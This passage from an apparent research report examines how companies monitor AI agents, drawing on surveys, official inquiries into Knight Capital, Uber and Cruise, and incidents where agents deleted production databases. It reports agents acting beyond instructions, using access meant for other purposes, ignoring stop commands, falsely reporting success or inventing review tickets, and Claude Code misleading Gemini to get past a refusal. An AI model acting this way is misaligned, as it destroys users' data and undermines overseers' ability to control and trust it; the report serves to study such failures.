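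More than half of the entries on safety and evaluation were blank (135 of 240). The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four products had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Large AI companies published the most. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety categories, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the agent maker Manus each had information in one.

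Monitoring features varied just as much. Ten products gave users a detailed trace with the model's reasoning visible, and six more showed summarised reasoning without the details of tool calls. Five let users watch critical actions live. The 13 business platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries blank, compared with 44% for chat products. For many of these platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Yet several let an agent start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and run without human involvement. A company may not find out what it can monitor on such a platform until after it signs the contract.

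The Index can't confirm or contradict Gravitee's 47% because it covers only what makers disclose, and customers can build their own monitoring around a product that has none. The Index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and specialised products such as agents that only write code, so it misses much of what the survey respondents had in mind.

### How much weight the figures can bear

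The loosest word in the surveys is probably "incident". Four of them asked whether an organisation had suffered one involving an AI agent:

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise, with Rubrik | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |
| Gravitee | A security or data privacy incident, experienced or suspected, in the past 12 months | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
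| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |

The highest figure is twice the lowest, and the two surveys by the same association differ by 18 points. Differences between the companies may explain some of this, but the wording of the questions must matter a great deal. An agent that gives a customer the wrong opening hours has arguably caused a disruption, but hardly anyone would call that a security incident. Gravitee's question includes suspected incidents, but the company announced in March that more than 90% of healthcare organisations "have experienced" an incident.

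Healthcare had the smallest share of unmonitored agents of the five industries, yet it reported more incidents than finance or transport. Hospitals may be riskier places for agents, or the difference may be noise. A high incident count can also be a sign of good monitoring, since a company that watches its agents will notice more of what goes wrong, and one that doesn't might report no incidents because it noticed none.

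Respondents have the same difficulty estimating how many agents they overlook. In the Token Security survey, 68% were confident that they could monitor their agents, although 82% of enterprises had unknown ones. If everyone answered both questions, at least half were confident despite having unknown agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes an even wider gap in a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence. Of these leaders, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. Such confidence would make the surveys understate how many agents go unmonitored.

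The sponsors have a commercial interest in alarming results. Gravitee, Rubrik, Zenity, Splunk and Cequence all sell products that a worried manager might buy, and they choose which questions to ask and which results to headline. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, nevertheless reports a more reassuring figure, that people verify 69% of the decisions agents make. This is hard to reconcile with Gravitee's finding that 47% of agents run unmonitored. If all agents make about the same number of decisions, people could verify at most 53% of decisions. Either the two companies surveyed very different organisations, or "verified" and "monitored" mean little without a definition.

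It is also unclear what counts as an "agent" in these surveys. Gravitee's average of 37 agents per company is hard to reconcile with a McKinsey survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents had agents beyond the pilot stage. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025), which cites the McKinsey survey, notes that it left out off-the-shelf tools. That may explain part of the difference, and some of Gravitee's respondents may have counted every chatbot and automated script.

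Given these problems, the surveys can't establish an exact share of unmonitored agents, a total, or an incident rate. The most reliable answers are about things a respondent can know directly. A manager may not know how many agents are running, but does know whether the company has tested its means of undoing an agent's actions, or whether anyone is assigned to monitor the agents. In surveys from several different sponsors, a large minority or a majority of respondents admitted to gaps of this kind. Managers have little reason to make their own companies look careless, so these admissions deserve some weight, although people who volunteer for a survey about agent security may be unusually worried about it.

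### Whether competition is to blame

None of these results shows that competition caused the neglect. Economist Enterprise comes closest, stating that "competitive pressure to adopt agents outpaces the infrastructure to control them". But the announcement offers this as an explanation for the 90% figure and reports no result from a question about rivals. An organisation without rivals could also adopt agents faster than it builds the infrastructure to control them.

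The answers about ownership suggest a more mundane explanation, that each department assumes another one is watching. In Splunk's survey, 42% of respondents said their main difficulty was that another team is responsible for AI. Haste can make this confusion worse, but it also occurs in companies that are in no hurry.

Some survey evidence suggests that companies are also holding back. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 69% of 150 IT and security decision-makers said that security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* draws the same conclusion from a Ponemon Institute survey, in which only 38% of respondents said that their organisations had adopted agents even partly. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* describes a study, led by the researcher Melissa Pan, of about 300 teams with agents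 in production. It reports that these teams responded to unreliable agents by giving them less to do, and that 68% of the agents ran for fewer than ten steps at a time. Agents limited in this way need less monitoring than agents that run overnight.

These findings make it unlikely that competition is driving most companies to deploy agents regardless of the risk. They don't refute the race model, because a company can delay some agents and rush out others, and Okta's sales benefit if security concerns are what keep customers from deploying agents. To test the effect of competition, a survey would have to compare similar companies with different numbers of rivals.

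## What official inquiries found in trading and self-driving cars

Surveys depend on what managers know and will admit, but government investigators can demand documents and testimony and check one against the other. Almost no inquiry into an AI agent has used such powers, so the best-documented failures of monitoring involve older automated systems. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car's operator told investigators that she had been using a work tablet just before the crash. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the tablet's logs recorded no such activity, and a video service's records showed that her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip.

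Official inquiries begin after an accident, so they can't show how often companies neglect monitoring without having one. Investigators also look mainly for causes and broken rules, so if they don't mention a company's rivals, they may not have asked about them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its automated systems traded billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had ordered. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed what happened, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

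According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with a software release. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, four weeks after the SEC approved it. So that its customers could take part, Knight wrote new code for its router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test Power Peg afterwards.

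Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and which staff generally did not review.

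When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

Senior staff at Knight noticed the unusual positions when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because they were building up in an account that also held shares from other sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight's main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

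Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers searched for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, about $10 million per minute of trading.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for dealing with the emails could have prevented the failure at Knight. The firm also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. One of its trading groups, however, already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits.

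The role of the deadline is less clear. The exchange set the date and had commercial reasons for the programme. Its sister exchange, NYSE MKT, said in a fee notice published by the SEC that the programme was designed to attract more retail orders. But the SEC did not find that Knight skipped the double-check to save time or hurried to keep up with other brokers. The case was about whether Knight's controls met the SEC's rules, so motive had little bearing on it.

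Much of the neglect predated the deadline. Power Peg had sat unused on the servers for nine years, and Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data. It fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders, and its later reviews did not consider that the router might malfunction. Since Knight itself bore the $460 million loss, it seems more likely that the firm did not recognize the risk than that it knowingly gambled to beat a rival.

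### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's self-driving car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

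When the software calculated that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, and not to alert the operator during that second. The car would then brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its own system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

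With these safeguards gone, Uber relied on the operator to prevent a collision. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. After introducing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do.

On the night of the crash, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

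A camera filmed the operator throughout, but Uber's supervisors rarely watched such footage, usually doing so only after someone had reported misconduct. Nobody had reported this operator. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed her videos, though it had rewarded her for good performance in late 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, but its checks remained infrequent. In effect, Uber was reviewing recordings to discipline individuals, when it could have used them to measure how often operators stopped watching the road.

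The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight and the actions of Herzberg, who had taken drugs and was crossing outside a crosswalk.

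Uber resumed testing nine months later with two operators in each car and Volvo's braking switched on. It had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its radars. A new camera system alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Arizona had suspended Uber's tests after the crash, so the company needed to satisfy regulators, and its quick adoption of these measures does not necessarily show that it had previously failed to understand the danger.

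None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions a rival or a deadline. The closest evidence of competitive pressure is Uber's statement that having one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars. This shows that Uber wanted to expand testing, but it would have saved on staff with or without competitors. The safeguards disappeared one at a time, each for a practical reason, as Rasmussen's theory of drift would also predict. Press coverage does mention rivals. For example, the Philadelphia Inquirer's (2019) article on the findings mentioned Alphabet, which had its own self-driving cars. But the existence of a rival doesn't show that Uber removed the second operator because of one.

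### Cruise's missing 20 feet

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise said in its statement on the accident that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Much of the official criticism concerned what the company did after the accident.

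The evidence on Cruise is weaker than in the other two cases. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) is only a few pages long. The fullest account is a report that Cruise and GM commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and that Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former workers, but some people declined to talk, and the lawyers did not interview regulators. They also left the safety of the cars to other experts.

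Even so, the report gives an unusually precise record of how news of the dragging spread through the company:

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 p.m. | The accident happens |
| 3 October, 2:14 a.m. | A video that shows the dragging becomes available, but nobody receives a notification |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer works out from other data that the car moved with the woman underneath, and posts this in a chat channel with 77 members |
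| 6:25 a.m. | The chief operating officer writes to six other senior leaders about it |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the video |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers present their analysis to senior leaders |

The video went unnoticed for more than four hours because Cruise's system notified staff only after it had uploaded all the car's data. That monitoring failure was easy to fix. But by the time Cruise began briefing officials later that morning, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging.

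Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the initial collision. Well into the afternoon, staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. In briefings with the DMV and the federal road safety regulator, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but didn't mention that the car had dragged her, and poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing it.

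Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the federal regulator. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. The people who had to approve that draft included a senior lawyer who, according to a colleague's notes, had called the dragging the "biggest issue" in a meeting that morning.

The DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed the DMV. The DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. CalMatters (2023) reported that Cruise insisted it had shown the complete video several times, while the California Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video Cruise had played. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead, but this conclusion is weaker because Quinn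 Emanuel did not question the regulators.

Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". On 3 October, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until they had fixed the software. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided the evidence did not justify doing so. Cruise closed its emergency group the same day. The car involved had stopped within seconds, but other cars with the same software could have made the same mistake for 22 days after the accident, until the DMV suspended Cruise's permit.

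The law firm Quinn Emanuel noted that the bad publicity came when Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco. This is evidence of commercial pressure, but not of a race with competitors. The firm attributed Cruise's conduct to poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of its obligations. The DMV made no finding about motive. Any claim that Cruise kept quiet to stay ahead of other robotaxi companies therefore rests on press accounts or inference.

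If Cruise was taking a calculated risk, it was a bad one. Fortune (2024) reported a possible fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up, but the company lost far more in other ways. A later Fortune (2024) article reported that after the DMV withdrew the permit, GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees.

### Lessons for language-model agents

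The lessons about stopping a system apply well to AI agents because they depend little on the technology. A company whose agent is deleting files faces the same choice as Knight's engineers did, and it needs someone with the authority to disconnect the agent before anyone has found the cause. A hasty repair could also make things worse, for example by restoring an earlier version of the agent's instructions with a fault that the newer version had corrected.

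Cruise's experience is relevant to any company that runs many copies of one agent. If the copies have the same model, instructions and permissions, stopping the one that caused harm leaves the same fault in the others. Someone has to decide whether to pause those too, preferably someone other than the executives who most want to keep them running.

Automatic limits from trading apply only partly to AI agents. A cap on deletions or payments could stop an agent, much as a firm-wide trading limit could have stopped Knight's router. But Knight could also have compared the shares customers ordered with the shares the router traded. A retailer that tells its agent to tidy up the complaints queue has no expected number of deletions to compare with the actual number.

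The Uber crash illustrates the risk of relying on one person to watch a machine, but experiments on human attention are better evidence of how well people monitor machines. For slower work than driving, such as sorting complaints, regular offline review could do much of the job that Uber needed a second person in the car for.

Proving that a repair has worked is harder for a language-model agent than for the software at Knight or Uber. Uber reran the circumstances of the crash with newer software and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. One successful rerun proves little about an agent whose behaviour varies from run to run. If a fault still occurs in 1% of runs, a company would need about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A language-model agent might also recognise a test, which was not a concern for Knight or Uber.

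Outside intervention is also less likely with AI agents. Cruise needed a permit to operate and had to report serious crashes to the federal regulator within a day. A company that runs an agent on its own systems usually needs no permit, so if its managers decide to keep a faulty agent running, there may be no regulator able to overrule them.

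## Incidents at companies that use AI agents

When an AI agent deletes a company's data, the public usually hears about it from the person who lost the data. The supplier may reply and journalists may compare the two accounts, but none of them can demand another party's logs. The victims' accounts appear within days and are often frank, but they come from people who are angry or embarrassed. Because reporting is voluntary, incidents that companies settle quietly with their suppliers never become public.

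### A deletion during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, spent 12 days trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds an application from a user's description. The agent could change the live database as well as the code. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), but it deleted data from the database. Fortune reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

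Replit apparently learned of the deletion from Lemkin's posts on X. By then the agent had made the damage look worse than it was by telling Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier state, could not restore the database. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked, but Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually.

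It is still unclear how much the agent deleted. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted data from the live database. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim that it had deleted the database, and that he would have found the claim was wrong. He may have meant only that the data was recoverable. NDTV reports that Lemkin also accused the agent of using fake data and reports to hide bugs.

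Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is the more important change, because an agent can't delete a live database it has no access to. Lemkin's freeze seems to have been an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow.

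### A clean-up that reached the live platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. In March he described the result in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a state file. He put the new site in the same Terraform project as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, though Claude Code advised him to keep them apart. He had also left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform started building everything again, and he interrupted it.

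Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old state file across, and he didn't notice the agent unpack it into the folder it was using. Terraform's list now described the live course platform. When the agent suggested having Terraform delete everything on the list, Grigorev allowed it to.

Grigorev noticed the database deletion when the course website stopped loading. The automated backups were gone too, because AWS deletes them along with the database. He paid for a better support contract, and AWS found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account. AWS restored the data 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

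People agree on most of the facts but not on the cause. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for delegating too much. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he adds that he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission checks, and that he saw the deletion command and didn't stop it. A formal approval gate might not have helped, since he saw the proposal and thought it sensible, not knowing that the state file had changed.

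Afterwards, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He switched on deletion protection, kept some backups outside Terraform's control, and set up a nightly job that restores a backup and checks that the database answers a query. He told Rootly that an agent working in development should have no access to the live database. He still keeps both projects in one AWS account, because full separation seemed too much work for one person.

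### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 it was using the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a login detail didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

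An AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an account by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent had found an access token, a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but it gave full control of the company's Railway hosting account. The database and backups were on the same volume, so deleting the volume removed both.

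Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect their cars. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, the recovery was apparently complete. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

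Mahmoud Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, wrote the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which contradicts Crane on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab lists more limited tokens that PocketOS could have chosen, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also wrote that the backups were deleted with the volume, as Railway's documentation warned they would be. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters.

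They agree that the main technical fault was that Railway deleted a volume immediately when a program sent the request directly, while customers who used the website had 48 hours to cancel. Railway has since added the same delay to direct requests.

A Railway spokesperson told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that the response was slow because a support engineer had believed someone was already working on the ticket.

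### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". Crane presented the reply as a written confession.

An agent's explanation of this kind is weak evidence. When a user asks an accusing question after a disaster, a language model generates a plausible answer from the conversation, including its rules and the user's anger. The answer may be right, but it is new text, not a record of what led to the action. Replit's agent said it had panicked. It also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, which he disproved by trying one. Its error about a fact so easy to check is a reason to doubt its account of its own motives.

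The trace and the configuration files are more useful than the agent's apology because they can show what its instructions were and whether it looked up what the volume contained. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the rule didn't strictly cover it, though the agent answered as if it did. That gap would be useful to someone rewriting PocketOS's rules.

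### An outage, a payment and months of invented tickets

Large companies rarely publish accounts as open as Grigorev's. In December 2025, engineers at AWS let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, which was based on four people familiar with the matter, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and a system used by customers was down for 13 hours.

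Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a role with badly configured access. Amazon says the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving its length, and does not describe what Kiro did. Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts conflict mainly over blame and scale, and both could be true if a minor service had a long outage. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, so it evidently thought its earlier controls were too weak.

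*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a collection of incidents, includes one in which an agent controlled the funds behind a cryptocurrency token. A stranger asked the agent for 4 SOL, a separate currency. The agent sent the stranger 5.2% of all the tokens in existence, worth about $270,000, and the token's price fell by 60%. Sending money was part of the agent's job, so its operator could not have banned transfers, but a cap on the size of each transfer would have been enough to prevent the loss.

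The same collection includes a failure that lasted for months. A user submitted corrections to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, through the chatbot Grok. Grok repeatedly told the user that the corrections were in a review queue, which did not exist, and supplied ticket numbers and deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The evidence is one user's post on X, which is much weaker than the evidence on PocketOS. But the post describes a fault that, like the retailer's mistaken refunds, would not set off an outage alarm.

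### Three ways of counting incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) finds AI incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. By mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. Hazards need not involve any harm, and one recent entry was a warning from China's minister of state security about AI threats.

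The monitor's AI-written summaries can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists the car rental software firm under real estate. It also gives the length of the outage as 30 hours, which was probably only the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post. The monitor is useful for finding news coverage, but researchers should not rely on it for the facts of a case.

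The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, most of them news stories, and groups reports of the same event under one number. The Replit incident is number 1152 and the PocketOS incident is 1469. Atherton (2025), in a quarterly review for the database, counted incidents 1153 to 1253 between August and October 2025, or about 34 a month. By 19 September 2026, the latest number on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was 1697, or about 42 a month since the end of October. The increase is weak evidence of a rise in agent incidents, because most of the newest entries concerned police officers misusing surveillance systems or people making fake sexual images, and one of the newest entries was based on a news story from 2022.

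Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, look for evidence that never reaches the news. They collected 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer did not intend.

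After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with scores of at least 5, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. About three-quarters scored exactly 5, and none scored 9. In the only incident that scored 8, a volunteer at matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

Two experts rated 52 posts by hand to check the scoring. The model's scores matched their consensus slightly more closely than the experts' ratings matched each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the scoring but doesn't show that the posts were true.

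The monthly count of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about scheming can't explain the whole increase. But several new agents came out during those months, and more people using agents would produce more incidents even if the agents behaved no worse. The researchers acknowledge this, and they can't calculate a rate of incidents per run because they don't have the number of agent runs.

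In August 2026 the Centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government funds, reported more than 300 incidents for July. That was almost double the number for June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). But the July count is about the same as the 319 for the month to 12 March. If the method has stayed the same, the count must have dropped considerably in between, so the figures don't show a steady rise. The OECD's monitor logged the announcement as a single incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

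Bordoloi, a columnist, objects that the Centre's paper relies more on the word "scheming" than on its data. The criticism is partly fair. An incident could qualify for the paper's collection without any concealment, and the examples of harm include DataTalks.Club, where the owner let the deletion go ahead, and Kiro, where Amazon blames an access setting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstood instructions might explain the most harmful cases better than scheming. Their collection is good evidence that certain behaviours occur outside laboratories, but poor evidence of motive or frequency.

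It also misses errors that nobody publishes. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases. As in the surveys, an error counts only if someone notices it, but here that person must also think it important and be free to publish it, which excludes many employees bound by confidentiality.

### Six patterns of failure

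Three more reports from the Centre's collection illustrate patterns that the database deletions don't. Each rests on what a single user posted:

- Claude Opus 4.6 reported that it had saved files to disk, and confirmed this twice when the user asked. It had not saved them, and the user lost the data.
- An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, published malicious packages to a public library of code, though it had proposed only harmless test packages. It kept acting after the user told it to stop.
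- Claude Code asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video and received a refusal. It then sent a misleading description of the task, and Gemini complied.

| Pattern and example | Would monitoring have prevented the loss? | Would narrower access? | Would tested backups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting beyond the task: Replit's agent deletes live data during a freeze | Only real-time blocking | Yes | Yes, and a rollback apparently did |
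| Using access meant for something else: PocketOS's agent uses a token for managing domain names | Only real-time blocking | Yes | Mostly, if recent and stored elsewhere |
| Silent error that accumulates: Grok invents review queues for months | Most of it, even with occasional offline review | No | No |
| False report of success: Claude Opus 4.6 reports files it never saved | Yes, with an automatic check that the files exist | No | No, as there was nothing to back up |
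| Repeated loops: the OpenClaw agent carries on after a command to stop | Partly, with a limit on repeated actions | Yes, without permission to publish | No |
| Faults spreading between agents: Gemini acts on Claude Code's misleading request | Only if it covers what passes between the agents | Partly, by limiting which agents can send requests | No |

Backups would have helped with the two deletions but with none of the other failures. A company that reads about PocketOS and improves only its backups is protecting itself against deletions, the kind of failure it was most likely to notice anyway.

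Backups still need testing. Crane and Grigorev each believed that he had recent backups, found that they had vanished with the database, and recovered his data only because the hosting company held another copy. A user of Google's coding agent Antigravity may have had no such copy. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the user asked the agent to clear a cache and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs and client work.

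Limiting an agent's access works best against sudden damage, and is harder to get around than a ban on particular commands. Grigorev pointed out to Rootly that a capable agent can often find another way to do what a filter blocks. But access limits don't stop an agent from misreporting its work, because it needs no special permission to do that.

Telling an agent to stop does not reliably stop it. In another case from the Centre's collection, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user sent it several commands to stop. The user noticed the problem immediately but needed a control outside the conversation, such as a way to cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

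### Ordinary failures blamed on AI?

Engineers were accidentally deleting live databases long before they used AI agents. Each of the larger losses here also required an ordinary human error, such as giving a token too many permissions or managing everything in one Terraform project. Amazon makes this argument about Kiro, saying that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. The remedies support this argument because they would have made sense twenty years ago. Replit separated its databases, Railway delayed its deletions and Amazon added a reviewer.

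The argument is right about what turned a mistake into a loss, but less convincing about what caused the mistake. An ordinary script would have sent Railway a deletion request only if somebody had written one into it. PocketOS's agent had no instruction to delete anything and found its own way to do it. Abdelwahab, who has reason to blame the customer, makes a similar point that agents act faster than people and stick less closely to what someone asked for. Grigorev thinks he would not have unpacked the live state file and then run the deletion if he had been working by hand, although a tired engineer might have.

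None of the three collections shows whether agents make such mistakes more often than people. A large company could find out by comparing destructive errors per thousand changes among agents and employees with the same permissions. No one has published that comparison yet, and each side has a stake in whether the cause is called "AI error" or "user error". Amazon sells Kiro, and Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his account.

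Crane also accuses the industry of connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, and points out that Railway had promoted its own connection service for agents the day before the deletion. This is at most weak evidence of competitive pressure. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's API had always carried out deletions immediately, so the missing safeguard probably predates the rush to sell to users of agents.

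Ignorance explains more of what Crane and Grigorev did. Both would bear any losses themselves and could have avoided them cheaply. Crane didn't know what his token could do, and Grigorev didn't know that his backups would disappear with the database. Grigorev had even received a warning from the agent, but he disregarded it to save a few dollars a month.

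## How OpenAI and Anthropic missed intrusions by their own agents

Crane and Grigorev were small customers who did not know how much their agents could destroy. OpenAI and Anthropic build the models themselves, and by 2026 both had automated monitors on some of their own agents. Yet that July both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI took more than a week to notice, and Anthropic took months. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' postmortems, written accounts of an incident, its causes and the changes that followed. The companies hold the logs, so they can date many events to the minute, but they also choose which of their decisions to explain.

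### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

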